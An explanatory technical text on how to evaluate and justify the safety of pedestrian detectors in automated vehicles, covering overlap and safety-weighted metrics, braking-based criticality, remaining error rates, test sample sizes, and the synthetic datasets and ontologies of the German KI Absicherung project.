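Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2020) gives the thresholds of two benchmarks. Pascal VOC counts a detection as correct at an IoU of 0.5 or higher, and KITTI, a collection of recordings from real traffic, uses 0.7 for some types of object.

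Suppose the true box around a child is 40 pixels wide and 120 pixels high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share an area of 30 × 120 = 3,600 pixels and together cover 50 × 120 = 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. The detection is a true positive at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as two errors, a false negative for the child and a false positive for the detector's box.

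Neither benchmark's threshold matches the safety contract. If the child is 50 cm wide, a 10-pixel shift corresponds to 12.5 cm, which the contract allows. The contract would also allow a shift of 16 pixels, or 20 cm, which reduces the IoU to 0.43. Testers using either threshold would then record a miss even though the detector had met the contract.

Suppose instead that the box has the right width and upper edge but ends 48 pixels too high, leaving out the child's legs. The IoU is again 0.6, but this error is far more dangerous if the car estimates distance from the lower edge of the box. With a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road and a child 20 metres away, a lower edge 60 cm above the ground would lead the car to estimate that the child is about 33 metres away. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises the standard overlap and distance measures more generally for treating many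 kinds of error alike.

The project's engineers wanted every test report to justify its IoU threshold, specify the conditions that the test covers, use the dataset's coverage to show that the result is statistically significant, and sort the failures into classes and analyze their causes. Benchmarks normally give false positives and false negatives the same weight. For a safety analysis, the engineers wanted to weight them differently and to define which misses matter in the particular system.

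### Why averages hide dangerous misses

Benchmarks often summarise a detector's performance in one number, mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds and averages the result over object types. Every pedestrian counts equally, whether near or far.

Volk and colleagues show what this can conceal in a KITTI scene whose speeds they increased so that a collision would occur. The detector found five of nine objects and drew no false boxes, so its precision was 100 percent and its recall 56 percent. Two of the four missed objects, including a cyclist, were on a possible collision course. Their own metric scored the scene 0.

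The metric starts from ordinary scores for detection and tracking and reduces them in three ways. It requires boxes to be more accurate when an object is close, it penalises missed objects that the car might hit, and it penalises late detection. For the first of these, Volk and colleagues rate how well the box covers the object, using

C = |D ∩ G| / |G|

In the example with the child, the box that is too far to the right covers 0.75 of her and the box without her legs only 0.6, so this measure separates two errors that have the same IoU. A function turns the coverage into a quality value x between 0 and 1, which also falls if the box is much too large. With y as the object's distance divided by the greatest distance in the test, the IoU is then multiplied by

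f = (x − (1 − x)(1 − y) + 1) / 2

For a box of perfect quality, f is 1 at any distance. For a box of quality 0.5, f is 0.75 at the far end of the range, which reduces an IoU of 0.6 to 0.45, and 0.5 directly in front of the car, which reduces it to 0.30.

For the second reduction, the metric predicts the movement of the car and all other objects for slightly longer than the car needs to brake to a stop. If a missed object comes within a defined safety distance of the car, the researchers estimate the speed of the impact and multiply the score by a factor that depends on the likely harm: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a high probability of death. The worst case in each frame determines the factor, which is how one missed cyclist could reduce the score for the whole scene to 0.

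This can change which detector looks better. On the KITTI recordings, Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). Volk and colleagues attribute such low scores to collision-relevant objects that the detector missed or located imprecisely. On a simulated country road, a third detector, RRC, had a recall of only 0.14 but a safety score of 0.79, which falls in the range the researchers label "very good". The detectors hardly ever found one of the scene's two objects, but it was too far away to matter for safety.

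I would be hard for a safety engineer to use such a score as an acceptance criterion, though.

The factors of 0.5 and 0.75 come from dividing the range between 0 and 1 into equal steps and are not based on accident data. A score of 0.5 may result from many slightly inaccurate boxes or from one missed car, and these errors correspond to different requirements in the safety argument. Volk and colleagues point out that the score covers only perception and does not guarantee that the car is safe.

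### Misses measured in braking effort

A newer approach expresses each error as a physical quantity. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ask how hard the car would have to brake because of a missed object. For an object that stands still, their equations reduce to

a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time of the system, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The maximum deceleration rate (MDR) of a miss is the highest value of a while the miss lasts. For a pedestrian standing in the lane of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the formula gives the following values.

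| Distance at the end of the miss | Required deceleration | Severity on the paper's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.1 m/s² | moderate |
| 30 m | 3.7 m/s² | moderate |
| 25 m | 4.6 m/s² | critical |
| 20 m | 6.1 m/s² | imminent |
| 10 m | 16.5 m/s² | beyond the physical limit of about 10 m/s² |

The car covers the 30 metres between the first and the fourth row in about 2.2 seconds. At 20 images per second, the detector can miss the pedestrian in about 43 consecutive images before the braking needed rises from gentle to an emergency stop. At 70 km/h, a pedestrian at 50 metres requires braking at 4.3 m/s², which is critical on this scale. The 50-metre range in the safety contract therefore makes sense only up to a certain speed, which the contract does not state.

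Kaul, of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, and his colleagues tested three detection systems on two large collections of driving data. Between 65 and 93 percent of the errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen for critical errors, which supports the suspicion that plain error counts consist largely of harmless cases. On one dataset, a system that combined camera and lidar produced far fewer false car detections than a lidar-only system (3,440 against 36,239) but more critical misses of real cars (919 against 696). All the systems ran at the same confidence threshold, so a different threshold might change the comparison.

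The number of critical misses depends heavily on the test used to decide whether a collision is possible. Kaul and colleagues' main test considers everywhere that the detecting car and the object could move within certain limits of acceleration, and ignores lanes and road boundaries. They found 2,946 critical or imminent misses on the first dataset with this test, and 47 with a stricter one that predicts a single path for each vehicle. About 90 percent of the missed cars that the main test classed as critical were outside the detecting car's path, and half of them were more than 20 metres to the side. But the stricter test can overlook collisions caused by swerving. They recommend their metrics for finding errors that deserve a closer look, and explicitly not for safety certification. They evaluated only cars and trucks, so the thresholds would need checking before anyone applied them to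 pedestrians, who can change direction within a step.

Other recent work tests a metric against what the car does. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* describes methods that run a driving planner first on the detector's output and then on the true positions, and compare the resulting plans. Its own metric, USC, requires the predicted box to cover the whole object, both as seen from the car and from above, so a box that left out a child's legs would fail. The paper compares USC with collision rates in simulations where the car reacted to the detections, which is the kind of support that a safety argument needs from a metric. *EPSM* (2025) adds errors in lane detection and again produces a single score between 0 and 1, but cautions that the score cannot guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

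### Remaining accuracy and remaining error

How much a missed detection matters depends on distance and speed. The rest of the car can also use the detector's confidence to decide whether to rely on an output. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures that account for this use of confidence. They assume that the car works normally when the network's confidence is above a threshold and switches to a fallback when it is below. Under this assumption, the most dangerous outputs are wrong ones with confidence above the threshold.

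- The remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is the number of confident, correct outputs divided by the number of all inputs.
- The remaining error rate (RER) is the number of confident, wrong outputs divided by the number of all inputs.

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, and the threshold is 70 percent.

| | Confidence of at least 70% | Confidence below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 930 | 35 |
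| Wrong | 8 | 27 |

The RAR is 93 percent and the RER is 0.8 percent. Ordinary accuracy, which ignores confidence, is 96.5 percent. The car uses its fallback for 62 images. If the engineers raise the threshold to 90 percent, the network may give 880 confident correct outputs and 3 confident wrong ones. The RER would then fall to 0.3 percent, but the car would need its fallback for 117 images, nearly twice as many. A network that was never confident would be useless, even though its RER would be zero.

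Lowering the remaining error rate (RER) also lowers the remaining accuracy rate (RAR), by amounts that vary greatly between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Henne and colleagues could reduce the RER from almost 12 percent to 2 percent by accepting an RAR of 75 percent. On handwritten digits, they reduced the RER from 0.3 to below 0.1 percent with hardly any loss in RAR. All their experiments, including one on German traffic signs, were on image classification, in which every image has exactly one correct label.

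KI Absicherung's engineers used the RAR in an example of an acceptance criterion for pedestrian detection. The detector should achieve an RAR of 95 percent, with the remaining errors spread equally over all scenarios, so that the probability of both the detector and the later component missing a pedestrian is low enough. The engineers offered this only as an illustration and did not derive the 95 percent, but the example is still useful because a real criterion would have to solve the same problems.

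One problem is that detection has no obvious equivalent of "all inputs". If the inputs are the real pedestrians, someone for whom the detector draws no box lowers the RAR but does not count towards the RER, because there is no wrong output with a confidence attached. A detector could miss 50 of 1,000 pedestrians completely and still have an RER of zero. Testers would have to count such misses as confident errors, since the car carries on as if the road were clear.

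The criterion also sets no limit on the RER. Two detectors could both have an RAR of 95 percent even if one is unsure about nearly all of the other 5 percent of cases, so that the car slows down, and the other is confidently wrong about all of them.

Spreading the errors equally across scenarios guards against a detector that fails mostly at night only if "equally" refers to rates. If 900 of the 1,000 pedestrians appear by day and 100 by night, 25 errors in each group mean an error rate of 2.8 percent by day and 25 percent by night. Equal rates would mean 45 errors by day and 5 by night. Even then, errors can concentrate on one group of people. If wheelchair users make up 1 percent of the pedestrians in every scenario and the detector misses all of them, the scenarios still have equal error rates. Equal rates are also a doubtful goal, since a miss at 10 metres is much worse than one at 50.

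Finally, the criterion depends on the later component catching most of the 5 percent of pedestrians that the detector misses. If it failed in 1 percent of these cases, both would miss one pedestrian in 2,000. But its failure rate may be higher for these pedestrians, because someone half hidden by a van may be hard to see for the camera and the lidar alike. If it failed in 20 percent of these cases, both would miss one in 100.

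### How many pedestrians a test needs

Suppose the engineers have agreed on a limit of one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, and the detector passes every test. It is possible to calculate how many tests they need. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of getting through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5 percent:

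(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the engineers can rule out miss rates above about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To support a limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters, they need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the detector misses once, they need about 47,000 encounters, and if it misses twice, about 63,000. A limit of 5 percent requires only 59 encounters without a miss.

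One in 10,000 is not an especially strict limit either. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet 50 relevant pedestrians a day would produce five misses a day, and the later component would have to catch all of them. Showing a limit of one in a million would require three million encounters without a miss. If the limit has to hold in each of 50 scenarios, even one in 10,000 requires 1.5 million encounters.

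These calculations hold only for independent encounters. At 20 images per second, a pedestrian in view for five seconds appears in 100 images, so 30,000 images may show only 300 people. If the detector finds each person in all of their images or in none, the test contains only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1 percent instead of 0.01 percent.

Detection results can differ between neighbouring images. The University of York describes a hypothetical case in which a network's confidence that it sees a pedestrian drops from 83 to 26 percent between consecutive video frames that look the same to a person. But many causes of a miss, such as an unusual coat or a parked van, last for several seconds. Kaul and colleagues found that a detection system missed a car in the lane ahead for 38 consecutive frames in one dataset, or about 19 seconds at two frames per second. In the other dataset,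 the same system missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds.

The risk implied by a miss rate per image depends on whether misses are independent from one image to the next. If a detector misses each pedestrian in 5 percent of images, independently, the probability of ten misses in a row is about one in ten trillion. If it instead finds the same 19 of 20 people in every image and never finds the other, its miss rate per image is also 5 percent, but one encounter in 20 is potentially fatal. Testers can tell these detectors apart by recording how long each miss lasts and how far away the pedestrian is when the miss ends.

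Separate encounters can also depend on each other. For example, thirty people at one junction on a foggy morning share the same fog, camera and background. Retesting on the same images after retraining adds no new encounters.

A simulator can easily produce 30,000 encounters, but they are independent only to the extent that the people, clothes, positions and light vary between them. The upper bound applies to the pedestrians and junctions that the simulator can generate. Extending it to real streets requires evidence that the test images represent those streets.

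## Evidence about the training and test data

The training images need as much scrutiny as the test images because they replace much of the specification. Leaving wheelchairs out of the images is like leaving them out of the requirements, and a wrong label is like a wrong requirement. If the labellers did not mark people on scooters in the training images, the network learns to treat scooter riders as background. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the testers will not count undetected scooter riders as misses.

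Several KI Absicherung partners, Herrmann, Witt and colleagues, in *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, therefore start the safety strategy from a detailed description of the environment in which the network will work. With such a description, engineers can try to show that:

- the data cover the ODD, so that every condition in it appears often enough;
- the data are representative, with common and rare conditions in suitable proportions;
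- the labels are correct;
- the test data are separate from the training data.

Training and test sets can share content even when they are stored in different folders. Neighbouring frames of a recording are almost identical, and in synthetic data the same digital figure may stand at the same junction in both sets. A detector can then score well because it has learned details of that figure, such as its coat. The partners used one official division of the project data into training, validation and test images. According to Nagel, they also discussed k-fold cross-validation, in which developers divide the data into k parts and train k times, each time keeping a different part for testing. This would have shown how much the scores depend on the division, but they decided against it because of the computing time.

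### Describing the junction

The partners adopted a model from the earlier German project PEGASUS, which describes traffic scenes in six layers, and two existing file formats, OpenDRIVE for road layouts and OpenSCENARIO for the movements of road users. Valeo added an overview of the scenarios in NCAP crash-safety tests, which come mainly from accident statistics, and its engineers' knowledge of situations that are difficult for lidar.

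The partners first recorded the elements of the junction, and how each can vary, in SCODE, a method for breaking a problem into dimensions and their possible values. Bosch wrote a program that converted the SCODE model into ten small ontologies, and Valeo merged them into one.

The ontology can also contain rules that a computer can process. In one example, the partners described the physical effects of a pedestrian's sunglasses and the probability that someone wears them as a chain of dependent factors. Such a chain can express that sunglasses are more likely in bright sun than in fog, so that a program generating scenes does not treat the two cases as equally plausible.

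The partners used the structured input space to define the ODD for the third batch of synthetic images and to prioritize parts of it. They also applied the ontology to the "assets", the digital people and objects that make up a scene. Valeo built a tool, Assonto, that generates its input form from the ontology, and the partners used it to describe each asset. Every asset has an identifier, so when the detector misses a pedestrian, a tester can look up which figure it was and how it was dressed. If the detector misses the same figure in twenty scenes, the figure is probably the cause.

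In 2020 Valeo evaluated the synthetic images and suggested improvements, especially to the variation in where pedestrians stood. The partners turned these suggestions into requirements for further road layouts.

However, an ontology contains only what its creators thought of. If nobody listed umbrellas, a dataset can cover every entry and still contain no umbrella. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) describes a partial remedy for a different task, detecting emergency vehicles. The researchers took their categories from public knowledge bases, including Wikipedia, instead of relying on their own memory. They arrived at six types of vehicle and set the share of the dataset that each should make up. A dataset passes only if it matches these shares. They still consider full coverage of the domain hard to ensure.

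### How many combinations there are

Even a complete list of features would leave too many combinations. Suppose the engineers describe a single pedestrian with modest, invented numbers of values:

20 figures × 10 poses × 50 positions × 8 walking directions × 5 degrees of occlusion = 400,000

and the surroundings with:

10 positions of the sun × 4 densities of fog × 4 sizes of puddle × 2 junctions = 320

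Together they give 128 million images. A computer that rendered one image per second would need about four years to produce them. With two pedestrians in the scene, the number rises to about 26 trillion images and the rendering time to about 800,000 years. Rules in the ontology can exclude implausible combinations, but even if they removed 90 percent of all combinations, rendering the rest would take about 80,000 years.

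Testers of conventional software often settle for covering every pair of values. Here that takes at least 1,000 images, because each of the 50 positions has to appear with each of the 20 figures. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 10,000 images, and every combination of four at least 100,000. The woman in the dark coat, under an umbrella, behind a van, in the evening, combines four features. A dataset that covers all pairs would contain umbrellas in the evening and umbrellas behind vans, but it might not contain all four features in one image.

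A statement such as "the dataset covers the ODD" therefore means little without the list of dimensions, the steps into which the engineers divided them, and the number of values they combined. The choice of steps is easy to overlook, but a dataset with four fog densities may omit the density at which the detector begins to fail.

### From a scene description to a labelled image

Gimm and Schicktanz give several reasons for working with simulated images. People have to label pedestrians in real recordings by hand, which is slow and expensive, and European privacy law restricts filming in public places. A simulator can also repeat a dangerous situation as often as the engineers want without endangering anyone.

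In the project's tool chain, a formal description first specifies the road, the assets, their positions and the weather. Rendering software calculates the light that reaches the virtual camera, and a sensor model turns it into an image. The software also outputs labels and other details about the scene (metadata). The consortium published some of the results as a dataset, which Stauner, Blank and colleagues (2022) describe in *SynPeDS*. The camera images have several kinds of label, including two- and three-dimensional boxes and the pixels of each person. Some also have lidar data and information about body posture. They designed the dataset for the systematic safety analysis of pedestrian detection.

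Intel built its own tool chain, VALERIE, which composes scenes automatically. Its dataset records how much of each pedestrian is hidden, accurate to the pixel (Grau and Hagn, 2023). The safety contract requires the detector to find pedestrians who are less than half hidden, and testers can use these metadata to select exactly those pedestrians and calculate the miss rate for them. An annotator looking at a photograph would have to guess how much of the body is hidden.

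Valeo contributed a lidar sensor model that can simulate either a real Valeo device, including the tilt of its rotating mirror, or a generic one with settings the user chooses. Realistic sensor effects made the points harder to label because a distorted measurement can land on the wrong object. The software first assigned each point to the nearest object. Valeo later produced an "ideal" set of points, without most of the distortions, as a reference.

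The partners generated some data with deliberately disturbed sensor signals. Testers can use such data to check whether a safety measure detects a known fault.

Some of the faults were accidental. A simulator stores the position of every pedestrian, but errors can still occur when the labels are transferred to the dataset. Valeo's developers found 3D boxes with the wrong rotation and alignment. In the first half of 2021, the third batch still had misaligned boxes, and the available corrections worked only for static objects, so the developers had to remove dynamic objects before training. Faulty boxes also distort the evaluation, because testers compare the detector's output with them. In the seventh batch from BIT Technology Solutions, one of the data producers, the lidar and camera were out of sync. Valeo left this batch out of its last release because including it would have required too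 many changes.

The selection of training images can weaken the safety argument even if every label is right. Valeo removed occluded pedestrians from the training data for its camera-lidar detector. Nagel does not mention the degree of occlusion above which Valeo removed them. If that threshold was below 50 percent, the training data lacked some pedestrians whom the safety contract requires the detector to find.

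### Whether synthetic images can replace real ones

One of the project's aims was to assess whether synthetic data can substitute for real data. Valeo originally planned to train a network on lower-quality synthetic images, then add photorealistic ones in stages, ideally up to 500, and measure how many it took to close the gap with real data. It also wanted to try generative networks that make synthetic images look more realistic.

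The first experiment that Nagel reports used SYNTHIA, a public synthetic dataset, and a segmentation network called DeepLabV3+. The scenes come in seven conditions: dawn, fog, night, spring, summer, sunset and winter. Valeo trained one "generalist" network on all seven and then trained copies of it further on one condition each. These "specialists" did better than the generalist in their own conditions. The generalist mistook part of a shadow for a road marking at dawn and a snow-covered pavement for one in winter, and the specialists avoided both errors.

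This comparison slightly favoured the specialists because they had received extra training. Valeo repeated it with a second type of network, SAN, and gave the generalist an additional round of training on all the data. The specialists still did better overall. This is a mixed result for a safety argument, because a car with seven specialists has to recognise which condition it is in, and several apply at once on a foggy winter evening.

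A later experiment used BDD100K, a large collection of real driving images. Valeo trained DeepLabV3+ four times on the same data with the same procedure. The score is mean IoU (mIoU), the average of the IoU values for classes such as "road" and "person".

| Test on BDD100K | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Four networks, each on its own | 56.6%, 57.7%, 57.7% and 57.5% |
| Weighted average of the outputs of three networks | 59.1% |
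| One network with averaged parameters from four stages of training | 59.0% |
| "Oracle" choice between two networks | 64.2% |
| "Oracle" choice between three networks | 66.7% |
| "Oracle" choice between four networks | 68.1% |

The "oracle" uses the true labels to combine the predictions, so a car could not use it. Its high scores show that the four networks make different mistakes even though their individual scores are nearly the same. In a strip at the edge of one image, however, every version saved during a training run labelled a fence as a wall.

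The best and worst of the four networks differ by 1.1 percentage points purely because of chance in training. If a network trained on synthetic images scored one point below a network trained on real ones, the engineers could not tell whether the images caused the difference. To compare datasets, they would have to train several networks on each one.

Valeo tested the combined networks on ACDC, a set of real images with fog, snow and night scenes, without adapting them to it. Averaging the outputs of three or more networks worked best, followed by averaging parameters, and then by combining only two networks. This is a fair test of how well networks trained on real images cope with unfamiliar weather.

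None of these experiments trains a network on synthetic images and tests it on real ones. They clarify how to run such a comparison but leave open whether synthetic images can replace real ones. Hagn, an Intel researcher on the project, came closer to addressing this question in his dissertation, where he adjusted the loss function to improve the detection of real pedestrians. His findings influenced both VALERIE and SynPeDS.

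The answer may also differ between training and testing. Synthetic training images are useful if they make the detector better on real streets, which developers can measure with real test images. Synthetic test images must meet a stricter condition, which is that the detector fails on them in the same situations as in reality. If a simulator made pedestrians at dusk slightly too easy to see, the images might still be good for training, but a test on them would give too low a miss rate.

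### Searching for corner cases

Real recordings contain few dangerous moments, so the partners searched for them in several ways. Valeo ran one network on camera images and another on lidar data and looked for scenes in which they disagreed. It recorded details such as road type, speed limit, light, weather and the position of the object. If the disagreements cluster at certain speeds, motion blur may be the cause, and the next recording drives should take place at those speeds. But the method cannot find a pedestrian whom both networks miss. The work package did not include labelling the new recordings or retraining the networks, so it did not complete the process from finding failures to improving the detector.

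Hagn compared the detector with a classifier that classifies pedestrians as detectable or not. If the classifier labels a person detectable but the detector misses them, the scene is worth examining. Such a scene closely fits the project's definition of a corner case, because the detector failed where it could have been expected to succeed. His second method was to search for failures by generating images from adjustable parameters.

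Existing classifications mostly sorted corner cases by how hard they are to recognise in images, from single pixels up to whole scenarios. DLR added a branch for traffic situations, divided into rule violations, such as running a red light, and atypical behaviour, such as reversing. The researchers then looked for one violation, the illegal U-turn, at their research junction in Braunschweig, which records the paths of all road users.

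They used about 700,000 paths from two weeks in June 2019. First they drew virtual lines across the western entrance and exit of the junction and selected every vehicle that crossed both. This gave 408 illegal U-turns. They did the same for pedestrians and cyclists on the western crossings. Where the path of a car and the path of a person intersected, they calculated two measures of danger:

- post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between the moments at which the two pass the same point;
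- time to collision (TTC) is the time left until they would collide if both continued as they are.

The minimum TTC captures situations that the driver defuses by braking, which PET alone would miss because the car then reaches the point much later.

The calculation produced 8,982 values. Seven encounters fell within the two-second limit for PET, about one every two days, and two of them involved the same car. In the most critical encounter, on the evening of 19 June, a pedestrian or cyclist passed the point 1.44 seconds before the car, and the TTC fell to 0.69 seconds. To check that the method did not depend on one road layout, the researchers also applied it to the southern side of the junction, where the smallest gap was 1.7 seconds.

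The recordings contain paths but no view from the car, so they could not be used to test a detector. DLR and the Institute for Automotive Engineering (ika) at RWTH Aachen therefore transferred the most critical encounter to the Leonberg junction in the project's synthetic scenes. They created 107 variations with different positions, poses, figures, light, fog and puddles, and matched one as closely as possible to the real conditions.

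Gimm and Schicktanz correctly conclude that this shows how to recreate a critical traffic situation synthetically, but they give no detector results for the 107 images. The scene is dangerous, but a person in plain view on a June evening may be easy to detect. It would be a corner case in the project's sense only if a detector failed on it. They also chose only one kind of violation, so it is unclear how many close encounters occurred at the junction in other ways.

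Turning a description into a scene can be largely automatic. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, 2022) proposed a master ontology for all the common categories of corner case. Software converts descriptions derived from it into the OpenSCENARIO format, which a simulator can run. This makes it easy to produce variations of known dangers, but new kinds of danger still have to come from people or recordings.

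### The argument for representativeness

Valeo first developed an argument for balanced training data. It then noticed that the same reasoning applies to validation and test data, and turned the argument into a general pattern in Goal Structuring Notation. The outline below combines this pattern with the original argument.

1. Goal: the dataset is representative of its target domain, for example the ODD.
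2. Strategy: consider each semantic dimension separately, such as the time of day or the age of the pedestrian.
3. Goal: every value of the dimension reaches a defined minimum in the dataset.
4. Goal: values that are common in traffic and values that are rare are in a suitable balance.
5. Evidence: the "true" distribution in the operating environment, and a numerical comparison with the dataset.

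The premise about the true distribution has the most direct evidence. DLR noticed that the project's synthetic datasets contained fewer pedestrians than real datasets such as KITTI, so it counted road users at its junction to find out what was normal. Pedestrians made up 5.2 to 5.8 percent of the 200,000 to 330,000 road users per week, and cyclists 6.1 to 6.5 percent. DLR also divided the junction into half-metre squares and counted the road users who passed through each. The producers of the synthetic data received these results as part of their requirements.

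This is how the pattern should work, with a measured difference leading to better data. But the counts come from one junction in Braunschweig and don't cover age, clothing or umbrellas. Somebody would still have to find out what is normal for most of the ontology's dimensions.

An error in the assumed distribution directly affects the test result. Suppose a detector misses 2 percent of pedestrians by day and 10 percent at night, and half of the test images show night scenes so that the rarer condition has enough examples. The miss rate in the test is then 6 percent. The expected rate on the street is 2.8 percent if 10 percent of real encounters happen at night, and 3.6 percent if 20 percent do. Engineers can correct for the extra night images only if they know the real share of night encounters.

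The minimum and the balance are harder to justify. At the end of 2020, the partners identified an unresolved question: how to weigh the detector's overall performance against its performance on rare cases. Adding images of wheelchair users to the training data may improve detection of them but slightly worsen detection of everyone else. Choosing an acceptable trade-off requires a judgement about how to distribute risk between people, which statistics cannot provide.

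Considering each dimension separately is also risky. A dataset with 1,000 pedestrians could look like this:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0 | 500 |
| Children | 500 | 0 |

If half of all real pedestrians were children and half of all encounters happened at night, this dataset would match both distributions exactly, even though it contains no children at night. Engineers can also check combinations, but given the numbers calculated above, they have to choose which ones matter.

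The three properties in Valeo's scheme were representativeness, fidelity (how realistic the data are), and accurateness. The partners worked through examples for representativeness and fidelity but not for accurateness, although the faulty 3D boxes would have made a good example.

For any such argument, the connection between the ODD and the images must be traceable. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes a formal way to trace it in both directions. An engineer could start from "heavy rain" in the ODD and find the images that cover it, or start from an image and find the condition that justifies its inclusion. Rabe argues that current safety standards leave such matters largely open. This criticism fits ISO 26262 better than the newer ISO/PAS 8800, which does address data.

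### Contributions from the sister projects

KI Absicherung needed data for one detector, while KI Data Tooling worked on the supply of data in general. According to *KI Data Tooling*, the summary of its final report, the partners developed methods for generating, preparing and selecting data and combined them in a common workflow. They used the workflow to assess how far the methods met the data requirements of the emerging ISO/PAS 8800, and they evaluated the data's suitability for training. The project also produced its own dataset. The summary gives no scores for these results, so it is stronger evidence that the methods exist than that they make a detector safer.

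Some of the work in KI Absicherung continued in KI Data Tooling. The partners compared the two projects' ontologies, and Valeo presented Assonto to KI Data Tooling, expecting it to be used there. DLR developed its search for critical encounters further in KI Data Tooling, where researchers also drew up a classification of corner cases in recorded paths.

KI Delta Learning dealt with another weakness of data evidence, which is that it goes out of date. A dataset may represent the ODD well until the manufacturer moves a sensor or sells the car in a snowier country. If developers can retrain a network on the differences alone, they need fewer new images. But safety engineers still have to check that the network has kept its earlier abilities, so the need for test data falls less than the need for training data.

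The same problem arose on a smaller scale in KI Absicherung when Valeo studied the effect of moving the lidar from the roof to the bumper. Public datasets are typically recorded with a roof sensor, but a bumper sensor needs no extra structure and is more attractive for production cars. Because the project's own data were not ready, Valeo used the Lyft Level 5 dataset, which was recorded with lidars in both places. The roof sensor recorded pedestrians' upper bodies much more densely than their legs, whereas the bumper sensors covered the whole body. A detector trained on roof data would therefore receive differently shaped point clouds of pedestrians after the move.

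Valeo then tried to sort the recorded pedestrians by posture to describe the difference more precisely. Similar views ended up near each other, but no overall order emerged that could serve as a posture label. Valeo planned next to retrain a detector for the new position and measure how many images this required, but abandoned this step because the synthetic data arrived late and had problems with coordinates and timing.

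### Synthetic and real data since the projects

Recent work has not settled whether synthetic data are good enough. In *Synthetische Daten, die die Realität ersetzen können* ("Synthetic data that can replace reality"), Sielemann, Wolf and colleagues are optimistic, based on a 2024 synthetic dataset of German traffic signs. Traffic signs are a favourable case, though, because they are flat and rigid, and regulations prescribe their colours and shapes. A simulator can therefore start from an exact design, which does not exist for pedestrians.

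The research project AIthena is more cautious. Its guidance, *Synthetic Data*, recommends using synthetic data alongside real data because synthetic data are less realistic. It adds that good simulation requires specialists in sensor modelling and model validation. AIthena's own dataset for vulnerable road users, *Synthetic data set generated using Simcenter Prescan* (2025), contains camera, lidar and radar data for a single simple scenario in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a vehicle. That is enough to try out a tool chain, but far too little to support a claim about an urban ODD.

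*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) compares the weaknesses of existing datasets. Real recordings such as Waymo Open Motion contain few safety-critical interactions. Synthetic datasets can include such interactions, but the people in them do not move naturally. According to the paper, SYNTHIA, which Valeo used, has varied behaviour at pedestrian crossings, but its figures do not behave like humans.

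For a detector that processes single images, unnatural movement of simulated pedestrians matters mainly because it puts them in the wrong places and postures. It is a larger problem for tests of the component that tracks pedestrians over time. Real people hesitate at the kerb, step back or start to run, so if simulated pedestrians cross at a constant speed, they are easier to track than real ones.

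## Evidence from tests for known weaknesses

A detector can do well on a representative set of images and still fail when those images are altered. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) shows a CityPersons image in which a modern detector finds a pedestrian directly in front of the car. The same detector misses that pedestrian when he adds salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white specks over the image. To find such weaknesses, testers have to decide beforehand what might go wrong, alter the images in that one respect, and compare the results.

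### The measures and where they act

The project sorted its roughly 80 measures by how much access to the network they need. Nagel compares this range with medical examinations, from looking for symptoms, through taking a temperature or injecting a contrast agent, to intervening in the body. The partners also combined measures from these groups. The aim was to turn the "black box" into an ever lighter "grey box".

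Schwalbe also sorts measures by the stage at which engineers use them, which is more helpful for planning a test.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Creating the network | manipulated training images; intermediate outputs that people can interpret; training objectives that reward robustness |
| Checking the finished network | heatmaps; analysis of learned concepts; formal verification; systematic searches for failures |
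| Driving | filters for the camera image; several networks that vote; monitors |

Formal verification is the only one of these methods that can cover every image in a range. A program calculates, layer by layer, which outputs the network can produce if each pixel may change by up to a certain amount. If all these outputs are acceptable, no image in the range can make the network violate the requirement. But the calculated range of outputs is usually wider than the real one, so a failed verification does not prove that a dangerous image exists.

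### Brittleness: requirement, test and training

KI Absicherung's engineers used brittleness as their worked example. They called a DNN robust if it achieves the required performance under all the disturbances it has to withstand. They proposed testing this with recordings tagged for real effects such as rain, and with copies of normal images to which noise, blur or colour shifts had been added artificially. The copies allow an exact comparison because everything else in the scene stays the same, but they only approximate the real effect. Valeo, for example, added salt-and-pepper noise and artificial fog to images from KITTI.

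The engineers wanted to base the strength of each disturbance on the ODD, the sensor and the data. To see how this applies to motion blur, suppose a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and exposes each image for 20 milliseconds. A pedestrian crossing 10 metres ahead at 1.5 metres per second moves by about 6 pixels during the exposure. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, everything in the image moves by about 14 pixels. Testing only up to 6 pixels of blur would therefore leave out a car turning at a junction, which is routine.

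The requirement also needs to limit the miss rate at each strength of blur. A detector might miss 2 percent of pedestrians without blur, 3 percent at 6 pixels and 15 percent at 14 pixels. The average is below 7 percent, but the car would be unsafe whenever turning blurred the image by 14 pixels.

To make a network more robust, the engineers used a training method called AugMix. For each training image, it does the following:

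1. It applies several short chains of random changes, such as shifts in contrast or colour.
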